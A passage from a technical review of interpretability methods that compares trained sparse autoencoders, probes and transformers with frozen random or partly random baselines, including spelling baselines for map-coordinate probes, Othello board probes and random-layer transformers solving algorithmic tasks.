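The frozen encoder is a more direct test of interpretability, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. It also had the lowest scores for probing with one latent, while the frozen decoders had the lowest editing scores. This is what one would expect if probing depends mainly on the encoder and editing also depends on the decoder.

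Some randomly chosen latents still had sensible descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with a given concept by chance. Probing then uses labelled examples to select those few, much as Baek and colleagues selected face units from an untrained vision network.

A dictionary can also do well at probing without any SAE training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a dictionary of 16,000 concepts built only from a transformer's unembedding matrix. It reached 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. Because the unembedding matrix is itself trained, this result is evidence about what SAE training adds but doesn't suggest that random directions would do equally well.

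### Why small adjustments can be enough

Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that the soft-frozen decoder succeeds because of "lazy training", in which a model with very many weights can change its output a lot while each weight stays close to its starting value, because many small changes add up. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions had hardly moved. They checked the directions only during the first tenth of training, so this doesn't show how far the directions had moved by the end.

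A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves more freedom than it may seem to. A decoder direction at that limit has the form

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*,

where *r* is its random starting direction and *u* is any perpendicular direction that training selects. The learned part makes up 36% of the squared length. If *u* is a real feature, *d* has a cosine of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

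Several latents can also represent a feature accurately together, even though none of them points along it. If *m* latents lean towards the same *u* and are equally active, their learned parts add up to 0.6*m*, while their unrelated random parts add up to only about 0.8√*m*. With ten latents, these sums are 6 and about 2.5, so the total has a cosine of 0.92 with the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within the allowed range of any starting direction. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder is unlikely to align with features beyond chance. But the calculation only rules out a decoder direction that points exactly along the feature, and a direction could still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

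The editing results suggest that the learned part of each direction matters a great deal. With a uniformly random frozen decoder, the editing score was 0.56. Letting each direction move until its cosine with its random starting direction fell to 0.95 raised the score to 0.68, and a limit of 0.8 raised it to 0.73. At 0.95, the learned part is less than 10% of the direction's squared length, so small adjustments are enough for most of the improvement.

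A large dictionary of random directions can reconstruct activations well even if none of the directions resembles a feature. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest one to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with it. But a sum of 160 directions, chosen one at a time as in the calculation for the artificial data, would explain about 70% of the variance of any activations.

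An SAE could still be useful as a whole if groups of latents carry the features. Korznikov and colleagues object that researchers label, steer and edit individual latents, so it matters whether each latent corresponds to one feature.

### Tests that detect a difference

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a stricter editing test. GPT-2 Small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The test is whether changing only a few SAE latents can reproduce the effect of copying in activations from a second prompt, for example one with a different name. Limiting the number of changes makes the test harder to pass, because almost any edit can be built from enough random directions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, SAEs with a frozen random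 decoder did markedly worse on this test than trained ones.

Researchers can also train an SAE twice from different random starts and compare the decoder directions. If two directions each keep a cosine of 0.8 with their own starting direction and move towards the same feature, the cosine between them is only about 0.36. So if training is lazy, the two runs should have few closely matching directions.

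In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of directions had a match in a second SAE when the SAEs had 512 latents, 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. Most of the directions in the smaller SAEs must have moved well away from their starts. The account is more plausible for very large SAEs like those of Korznikov and colleagues. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that one SAE design seemed unusually stable only because both runs had started from the same directions, so the starting directions can still influence the directions an SAE has after training.

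Comparing SAEs across random starts can also reveal differences between trained and random networks that description scores don't show. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs for a trained GPT-2 shared a large set of directions from one start to another, while SAEs for a random GPT-2 shared few, though the descriptions could score highly for both.

Ordinary SAEs, with no frozen parts, can also get similar scores with mostly different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction and single-latent probing scores were already close to the full-data scores. But for one Gemma SAE, only 2% of the latents closely matched those of the full-data version at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at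 50 million.

Latents can become less reliable even as reconstruction improves. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) increased the number of active latents in TopK SAEs from 32 to 128. Reconstruction improved, but when they paraphrased the text, the probability that a rarely active latent stayed active fell from 0.65 to 0.50.

### How far the conclusion reaches

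Korznikov and colleagues suggest in the abstract of their November 2026 revision that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". They draw a weaker conclusion in the ICML 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features.

The evidence supports the weaker version well. The baselines don't justify the stronger one, because each kept a trained encoder or decoder and some tests distinguish them from fully trained SAEs.

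TopK recovered far more of the artificial features than the other designs, but on Gemma its partly random versions again scored close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its advantage on artificial data doesn't carry over to real activations. But that inference relies on the same scores they found too insensitive to confirm learning. The scores could look much the same whether TopK recovers many of Gemma's features or few.

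## Separating what comes from the input from what training added

A high score on a trained model can have several sources. The input words may reveal the answer, the trained embeddings may supply it, or the layers may pass it along or compute it. Researchers can separate these sources by applying the same method to simpler systems and comparing the scores.

### Splitting a score into four parts

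Suppose a probe scores *S*_trained on a late layer of a trained model, and guessing scores *S*_guess. The difference splits into four parts:

*S*_trained − *S*_guess = (*S*_text − *S*_guess) + (*S*_embed − *S*_text) + (*S*_random − *S*_embed) + (*S*_trained − *S*_random).

Here *S*_text is the score of a probe that is given only a simple description of the text, such as a list of its tokens. *S*_embed is the score on the trained embeddings, and *S*_random is the score on the same embeddings after they have passed through random blocks.

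| Contribution | Comparison that measures it |
|---|---|
| The input text | Probe on tokens or spelling, minus guessing |
| Training of the embeddings | Probe on trained embeddings, minus probe on the text |
| The architecture | Random blocks on trained embeddings, minus the embeddings alone |
| Training of the blocks | Trained blocks, minus random blocks on the same embeddings |

The parts always add up to the total because the intermediate scores cancel, but some parts can be negative. Their sizes also depend on the probe and on how much labelled data it gets. In Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech tests, for example, trained embeddings helped most when labelled examples were scarce.

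### Place names and map coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran place names such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea" through language models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. They measured success by *R*², which is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average location and 1 for perfect predictions. On a dataset of 39,585 places around the world, the probe on Llama-2-70B reached 0.91. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn linear representations of space.

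*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the experiment on Pythia-160m, the smallest model in the original study. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a name and compared the trained model with 100 copies that had random blocks but kept the trained embeddings.

The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, and passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. This difference is very reliable but not necessarily large. If the random copies varied with a standard deviation of 0.004, for example, 25 standard deviations would be a difference of 0.10 in *R*².

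Random blocks also lose some spatial information, which accounts for part of the trained blocks' lead over them. For example, if the trained model ended at 0.50, it would be 0.12 above the random copies but only 0.05 above its own embeddings. To show that the trained blocks build up spatial information, researchers should therefore also compare them with the embeddings.

The re-test supports the claim that training gave the model some geographic information beyond what its embeddings contain. It gives less support to the idea that the model has a map. The trained blocks may just be better at combining a name's tokens to identify the place's country, and the probe could then learn where each country lies.

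Gurnee and Tegmark had raised this possibility themselves, and they tested it by leaving every place in a country out of the probe's training data, one country at a time. The error for each place is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. Guessing would give 0.5. Holding out countries raised the error for Llama-2-70B from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, because features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

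There is also some evidence that a model uses its information about time. Fixing the activation of one neuron in Llama-2-7B changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

The re-test covers only Pythia-160m, and larger models scored higher in the original study. It therefore doesn't show how much of Llama-2-70B's score of 0.91 comes from the embeddings and how much from the blocks. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest tracking a model across training checkpoints to find when separate features for being in a given place become a coherent geometry. The same measurements could show whether the embeddings acquire spatial information before the blocks add to it.

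### What the spelling of a name gives away

The re-test also has no baseline without trained embeddings, so its score doesn't separate the contribution of the text from that of the embeddings. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) provides such a baseline for the original datasets. Garg counted the sequences of two to four characters in each name and trained several kinds of regression to predict the location or date from these counts, without using a language model. Spelling helps predict location because many places in a region share endings such as "-ville" or "-shire".

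For places around the world, spelling alone gave an *R*² of 0.61, higher than the 0.45 from Pythia's trained embeddings, although the two studies used different features and regressions. The input text could therefore account for all of the 0.45. Repeating the re-test with random embeddings would show how much training contributed.

Garg calls the score from the text the floor and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. The share of the distance between them that a probe covers is

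*U* = (*R*² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The next table gives the results for Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, with the ceiling set to 1.

| Names and what the probe predicts | Spelling alone | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | *U* for Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places, location | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| US places, location | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City places, location | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
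| Historical figures, year of death | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| News headlines, publication date | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The probes do much better than spelling alone at the scale of a country or the world, but not in New York City, where many of the names contain a borough or a number. Llama-2-70B's score there is within the margin of error of the score from spelling. Gurnee and Tegmark had noticed that the largest model did relatively well on New York City and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities, but spelling could also explain that result.

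The values of *U* are approximate. The true ceiling is probably below 1, which would raise them, while a better regression on the text would raise the floor and lower them. *U* also doesn't separate trained embeddings from trained blocks, since both count as part of the model.

The ceiling, which is the best score possible from the input, matters when researchers compare scores on different data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, given each study's result and sampling variance. The best weighting also depends on how much the true effects vary between studies, which the model has to infer. A probe for the total weight had an *R*² of 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data with more sampling noise. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the distance from floor to ceiling on the familiar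 data and 82% on the noisier data, so the drop came from the data rather than from the model representing the total weight less well.

### Same words, different answers

Many baselines of this kind work with words instead of spelling. A bag-of-words classifier uses how often each word occurs but not the order. If a probe on a trained model scores no higher than this classifier, the probe's success isn't evidence that the model combined the words. Researchers can also shuffle the words of each input before running the model. Any success the probe still has can't depend on the original order. A drop in its score is harder to interpret, because the model was trained on little shuffled text and may process even the individual words differently.

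Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing normal sentences that share nearly all their words but have different answers. Garg examined probes that Marks and Tegmark trained in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones. One dataset contains statements about which country a city is in. Another inserts "not" into the same statements, so every true statement becomes false and vice versa.

Garg trained a text-only classifier on the first dataset and tested it on the second. It was right only 35% of the time, because it had memorised some city-country pairs whose labels the second dataset reversed. The published probes scored 75% on Llama-2-13B but only 37% on Llama-2-70B. The probe on the larger model may have detected whether the city and country belong together, which doesn't change when someone adds "not" to the sentence.

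Training on both datasets rules out this shortcut. Garg then tested the text-only classifier and the probes on negated statements about Spanish–English translations. The classifier scored 50%, and the probes scored 96% and 99%. This is good evidence that the models represent something about truth that the wording doesn't reveal.

Without such a design, a classifier can score well from the wording alone. In two datasets that compare numbers, the text-only classifier scored 97% and 99%, since a statement that a very high number is larger than another is usually true. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", it got every statement wrong. Garg found the same weakness in published probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but the conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, and a text-only classifier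 scored 92% to 98%.

### Subtracting what the current token explains

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a token-level baseline too. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents in a public SAE for GPT-2 Small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. They argue that this happens because the last few tokens determine most of the activation, even in deep layers, and because some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others, so the SAE can reduce its average error by memorising them.

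They therefore added a lookup table to the decoder, with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b* + *W*_lookup(*t*),

where *t* is the current token. Each vector starts as the activation that the token produces with no text before it, and training then adjusts it. The table supplies a standard reconstruction for each token, so the latents can specialise in how the context changes it.

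In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, SAEs with the table needed about 25% fewer active latents for the same reconstruction quality. Fewer than 5% of their latents responded strongly to any token on its own. In layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, a larger model, replacing the activations with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction increased the prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for an SAE with the table.

Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each SAE without knowing which SAE they came from. On a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, adding the table raised the average for TopK SAEs from 1.7 to 3.0. These ratings are closer than token entropy to the measure of abstractness that Heap and colleagues called for. But they rely on human judgement, and Dooms and Wilhelm call the result preliminary because the sample is small.

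A lookup table could also make comparisons with random transformers more informative. It should replace most of the single-token latents that gave random transformers high scores, so the comparison would focus on latents that depend on context. Random transformers would probably still have some context-dependent latents, because their attention layers mix in nearby tokens.

### Board positions that no single move determines

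Another way to reduce the input's contribution is to choose a property that no single token carries. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. A disc can change colour several times, so its current colour depends on the order and position of many moves.

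In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The transformer received only the names of the squares played. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. They trained a second copy on about 110,000 championship games.

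They then trained probes to classify every square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47%. The table gives the range of error rates (%) across the eight layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9 | 23.6–24.3 | 20.4–23.1 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4–26.4 | 9.4–12.8 | 1.7–11.3 |

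The probe's error rate on the untrained network was well below 47%, which it could achieve just by detecting which squares were occupied. Apart from the four squares that start with discs, a square is occupied if its name appears in the list of moves, and random layers preserve that information. A probe that knew which squares were empty and guessed the colours of the rest would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The actual error rate was slightly higher, so there is little sign that a probe could read the colours from the untrained network.

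This fits the theory of random features. The activations still determine the whole board, but the colours result from a long series of steps, each dependent on the ones before, so the probe would have to learn the rules of the game to work them out.

The comparison with the untrained network also answers the objection that the nonlinear probe might have computed the board state by itself. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26% on the untrained network, barely better than a linear probe, and 1.7% on the trained one. The difference therefore has to come from what the network learned.

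A classifier tested by Garg is a stricter baseline than the untrained network. It received information about whether each square had been played, by which player and how long ago, but nothing about flips. Its error rate was only about 20%, lower than that of any probe on the untrained network. It also matched the best linear probes on the trained network, so information about flips is needed only for the nonlinear probes' best results.

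The trained network linearly represents whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict these labels and reached 99.6% accuracy. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which a linear probe cannot compute from those two features.

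Their comparison with an untrained network is less convincing than the one by Li and colleagues. Their probe on the untrained network was only 34% to 37% accurate, although choosing the most common state of each square at each point in the game would give 61.8%. The probe was probably a poor fit, which makes the gap between the trained and untrained networks look too large. Garg's classifier without flips is a better baseline for these labels. It scored 81%, compared with 99% for Garg's linear probe on the trained network.

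Both groups also changed the activations so that the probe would read a different board. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the average number of errors per position fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it. The network therefore uses the board information, which we couldn't learn by comparing it with an untrained network.

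The 2024 chess result by Karvonen and colleagues, which Heap and colleagues cite, may have a similar explanation. A chess position also depends on the whole sequence of moves, so latents for single moves would capture little of it.

### Measuring how features depend on each other

Token identity survives in a random network's activations, but random weights should not connect features in an organised way. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) therefore measured these connections in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one SAE on the input to the MLP, the small network inside each transformer block, and another on its output. If the MLP computes in an organised way, each output latent should depend on only a few input latents.

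For each pair of latents, they calculated how much output latent *i* changes when input latent *j* changes slightly:

*J*ᵢⱼ = ∂*z*ᵢ(output) / ∂*z*ⱼ(input).

These derivatives form a table called the Jacobian. The researchers trained both SAEs together, with a penalty on the size of its entries:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + (*λ*/*k*²) Σ |*J*ᵢⱼ|.

*x* and *y* are the MLP's input and output, *k* is the number of latents active at a time in each SAE, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Setting *λ* = 0 gives ordinary SAEs. With 32,000 latents on each side, the table has about a billion entries for every token, but only 32 latents are active on each side, so the researchers needed to calculate only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries. Training a pair of these SAEs took about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

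A derivative describes only small changes, so a large change in an input latent might still affect the output latent even when the derivative is near zero. The researchers checked this by lowering input latents by 1, a large change relative to their median value of 2.5. In 97.7% of cases, the derivative almost exactly predicted the change in the output latent.

They then compared a trained Pythia-410m with a copy that had random weights, using 10 million tokens of text. For both kinds of SAE, the trained model had a smaller share of entries above a given threshold, though the gap was fairly small with ordinary SAEs. Adding the penalty reduced the share in both models, but by much more in the trained one, so the trained model had sparse connections that the random one lacked.

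The two kinds of SAE had similar description scores, so those scores alone would not have revealed the random model's denser connections. Denser connections are expected from random weights, because they send each input direction to a random output direction, which overlaps slightly with many output latents.

A count of entries above a fixed threshold also depends on their overall size, which can differ between trained and random models for reasons unrelated to sparsity. Farnik and colleagues considered this problem when they compared the two kinds of SAE, and it applies equally here. They describe the result as preliminary. The method also covers only one MLP at a time, so it can show that training organised the connections within a block but not how the blocks work together.

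## Transformers with frozen random layers that solve algorithmic tasks

Probes show only what information random layers preserve. To study what these layers can compute, researchers can freeze them and train only the parts of the network before and after them. Zhong and Andreas (2024) did this with small transformers in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, and the models learned to add ten-digit numbers and look up items in a list with 100% accuracy. Their attention patterns looked like circuits known from fully trained transformers, even though the attention weights were never trained.

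### How training can steer a random attention layer

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector *h*ᵢ at position *i* by three weight matrices, which gives a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. The head's output at position *i* is a weighted average of the values at that position and all earlier ones. The weight on position *j* is proportional to

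exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*),

where *d* is the number of entries in a query. A position therefore receives most of its information from positions whose keys match its query. The MLP that follows processes each position separately.

If *W*_Q and *W*_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, the match between two positions is

*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ = *h*ᵢᵀ (*W*_Qᵀ *W*_K) *h*ⱼ.

Even when the matrices are random and frozen, training can change the attention score between two tokens by changing their vectors. For example, it can make one token attend to another by moving the first token's embedding towards the direction *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K*h*ⱼ. An embedding of 1,024 numbers leaves room to adjust many such scores at once.

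### Four tasks

Zhong and Andreas used transformers with two layers and 1,024 activations at each position. They froze the internal weights at their random starting values and trained the token embeddings, the positional embeddings (one vector for each place in the sequence) and the unembedding matrix. For decimal addition, they trained about 104,000 parameters and left 25.2 million random. Heap and colleagues, by contrast, studied random transformers whose embeddings had not been adapted to the random layers.

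The tasks were:

- Modular addition: add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199. They held out 5% of the 39,601 possible pairs for testing.
- Needle in a haystack: look up an item in a list of up to 30 pairs. After "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", the answer is 2.
- Decimal addition: add two ten-digit numbers, given as digits in reverse order.
- Parenthesis balancing: say whether up to 60 parentheses form properly nested pairs.

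The table gives median test accuracy (%) over ten runs.

| Task | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 | Random layers, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.2 | 1.3 |
| Needle in a haystack | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| Decimal addition | 53.0 | 100 | 100 | 67.5 | 26.6 |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100 | 92.3 | 100 | 100 | 87.3 |

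The random layers need to be wide. With only 16 activations per position, a fully trained transformer still does modular addition almost perfectly, while one with frozen random layers performs close to chance.

Parenthesis balancing is weaker evidence than the other tasks. Zhong and Andreas also trained a transformer that used a plain running sum of the earlier vectors instead of attention. It scored 97.3% on parentheses but only 17.7% on the haystack task and 26.4% on decimal addition, so those two tasks require attention that responds to the input. Zhong and Andreas attribute the fully trained transformer's 92.3% on parentheses to poorly chosen training settings.

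They also conclude that random transformers contain circuits for such tasks and LSTMs do not. But their LSTMs were fully trained, so the 53% on decimal addition doesn't show what an LSTM with random layers could do.

### Which trained parts matter

They then froze some of the embeddings or the output layer as well. The next table gives the accuracy (%) of these versions.

| Task | Token embeddings and output layer trained | Only the embeddings trained | Only the output layer trained |
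|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, training pairs | 100 | 68.3 | 47.9 |
| Modular addition, test pairs | 100 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Needle in a haystack | 98.5 | 100 | 17.7 |
| Decimal addition | 48.5 | 100 | 27.3 |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100 | 100 | 92.3 |

A network in which only the output layer is trained is a linear classifier on random features. On modular addition, it fits almost half of the training pairs but does no better than guessing on new pairs. A linear probe on an entirely untrained transformer would therefore not find the sum of the two numbers.

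Training the embeddings alone is enough for three of the tasks, so most of what these models learn must be in the embeddings. Decimal addition also needs trained positional embeddings, probably because the network has to line up the matching digits of the two numbers.

### Memorisation and stories

Random layers did much worse when the task was to store facts. Zhong and Andreas gave each of 262,144 pairs of numbers a random label between 1 and 512, which takes 9 bits to store. A fully trained transformer of width 128 memorised 80.5% of the labels, and one with random layers memorised 4.5%. The transformer with random layers had fewer trained parameters, but it also stored only 0.41 bits in each, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained one. Zhong and Andreas write that input embeddings can hold much of a model's knowledge, but by these figures they store it inefficiently if the layers behind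 them are random.

They also trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI. The best random-layer model had a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. A loss of 2.64 is equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens, and 1.35 to choosing among about 4. The random-layer model had about 10 million trained parameters and did roughly as well as a fully trained transformer with 0.7 million. Its stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic but made little sense. Four-layer random models did worse than two-layer ones.

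### A lookup circuit made of random weights

In the haystack task, the attention patterns are easy to interpret. With the input "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", one head in the first layer makes each value attend to the letter before it, so the vector at "2" also contains information about "b". In the second layer, the final "b" attends to the value whose vector contains information about "b", and the network copies the answer, 2. In fully trained transformers, researchers call this arrangement an induction head.

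The attention pattern and the perfect accuracy are the evidence that the random-layer model uses this circuit. Switching off the two heads would test this more directly.

### Modular addition step by step

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that trained networks use for modular addition. Both place the numbers on a circle. The embedding of *a* contains the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number.

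The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two points, which requires multiplying their coordinates. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead:

average = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

For 10 and 3, the average points in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1.

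Random layers can do both steps of the Pizza algorithm. A head that gives two tokens about equal weight averages them. Doubling the angle takes a nonlinear function, but almost any will do. Suppose the average has length *r* and direction φ. A random MLP unit then receives an input proportional to *r* cos(φ − φ₀), where φ₀ depends on the unit's random weights. If the unit applies ReLU, its output is proportional to

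*r* [0.318 + 0.5 cos(φ − φ₀) + 0.212 cos 2(φ − φ₀) + …].

The third term contains the doubled angle 2φ, which equals *w*(*a* + *b*). Thousands of units each have a different φ₀, so training can find output weights that make the other terms cancel in the weighted sum. The output layer can then give each candidate answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the correct answer. Zhong and Andreas used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and a similar argument applies to it.

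The algorithm fails when the two points are opposite each other, such as 10 and 4 on the clock, because their average is the centre of the circle. Networks can avoid this by using several circles with different values of *k*, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and Andreas estimate that three circles are enough, which takes only six dimensions.

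Their trained embeddings formed a circle, but it is less clear which algorithm the network used. Zhong and colleagues distinguish the two algorithms with two metrics. Gradient symmetricity measures whether the output responds the same way to small changes in either embedding. Distance irrelevance is high if the correct answer's score does not depend on *a* − *b*.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
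|---|---|---|
| Clock example | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Pizza example | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Transformer with random layers | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Zhong and Andreas say their result is consistent with a Clock-like solution, but the first score is much closer to the Pizza example's, so the network may use a variant of the Pizza algorithm. Transformers rescale their vectors to a standard length before each MLP, which could remove much of the effect of *r* and with it the dependence on *a* − *b*.

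### Evidence for subspace selection

The circle occupies only two of the network's 1,024 dimensions. Zhong and Andreas propose that training the embeddings generally works this way, by keeping the activations in a small subspace where the random layers already compute something useful. They call this "subspace selection".

In the modular addition model, the ten directions in which the activations varied most accounted for 73% of the variance in the embeddings, 64% after the first layer and 45% after the second. If the activations varied equally in all directions, ten of them would account for about 1%. The ten most variable individual units accounted for only about 3%, so the network spreads its activity across many units instead of relying on a small group.

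Fully trained models often use small subspaces too. In the haystack task, the top ten directions after the first layer accounted for 84% of the variance in the fully trained model and 30% in the one with random layers. On stories and memorisation, however, the variance was more concentrated in the random-layer models, which may help explain why they did worse.

In a second experiment, Zhong and Andreas generated small random transformers as targets and trained the embeddings of a larger random transformer to imitate them. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 and then 32. This fits the idea that embedding training can find only computations that need few dimensions, although wider targets may also be harder to imitate for other reasons.

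Subspace selection is more likely to come from the trained embeddings than from rank collapse, which Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) suggest as the cause in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* In rank collapse, the vectors at different positions become more alike as they pass through random layers, so the activations should become more concentrated at each layer. Instead, the concentration fell with depth in the modular addition model, and in a four-layer story model it fell from 43% in the embeddings to 32% after the last layer.

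Rank collapse better explains why deep random transformers fail. In Dong and colleagues' tests of decimal addition, a transformer scored 100% with two random layers and 23.5% with eight.

### The embedding as a program

Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, proved that a wide enough random transformer can exactly reproduce every transformer of a given size, with the right input embedding for each. They compare the embedding to a program and the random layers to the computer that runs it. The proof covers attention-only transformers and extends to residual connections and some kinds of MLP, but not to standard layer normalisation, the rescaling step that most transformers use.

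The required width grows quickly with depth. To reproduce a target's attention patterns, a network with *H* heads per layer and *L* layers needs a width of at least *H*^(*L*/2) if *H* is 2 or more. For 12 heads and 12 layers, as in the smallest GPT-2, that is about 3 million, while that model's actual width is 768. The theorem therefore does not mean that an ordinary random transformer contains every capability of a trained one.

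Gradient descent may also fail to find a suitable embedding even when one exists. Liu and colleagues trained embeddings and an output layer for a two-step version of the lookup task, where guessing gives 20% accuracy. Random attention layers alone reached 30.5%, although the theorem guarantees that a solution exists. Adding residual connections and layer normalisation raised accuracy to 85.7%, but the proof does not cover one of these two components.

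The result also weakens the idea that a random network already has a capability such as addition. If the same layers can carry out every computation in a large class, depending on the embedding, then addition is present only in the sense that all the others are.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) studies transformers in which even the embeddings and output layer are random. Hsu and Lai prove that a single random attention layer can approximate any function from a broad class if it receives a suitable prompt made of vectors instead of words. They calculate each prompt vector from an example input and its desired output, so all the information about the function is in the prompt. For a new input, attention averages the example outputs, giving more weight to examples closer to that input, much like a kernel method.

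### Selecting weights without changing them

Another way to get useful behaviour from random weights is to remove some of them. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave every weight in an image classifier a score and used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Training changed only the scores, not the weights. A connection's score rose if adding its contribution would reduce the loss, so a removed connection could re-enter the network.

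On ImageNet, a random Wide ResNet-50 with only 30% of its weights kept (20.6 million) reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. Full training of the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%. The 73.3% result required weights of equal size with random signs within each layer, and Gaussian weights gave 68.0%.

Training here consists of choosing which weights to keep. Choosing 30% of 69 million weights can encode up to about 61 million bits, so the choice can hold a lot of information from the training images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest with 30% to 70% of the weights kept, the range with the most possible subnetworks. If all the weights are kept, there is no choice to learn and the output is random.

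The method also works for transformers. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built several layers from one random layer by selecting different weights for each. On two translation benchmarks, the resulting models scored 29.45 and 17.29 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With pretrained embeddings, they scored 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of a trained transformer's scores.

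Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* that removing weights from a random attention layer with enough hidden dimensions can closely approximate any trained one. This works because attention scores depend on a product of two matrices, *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K. Removing entries from two random matrices and multiplying them can approximate an arbitrary matrix, whereas removing entries from only one cannot.

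### Frozen transformers on images and expressions

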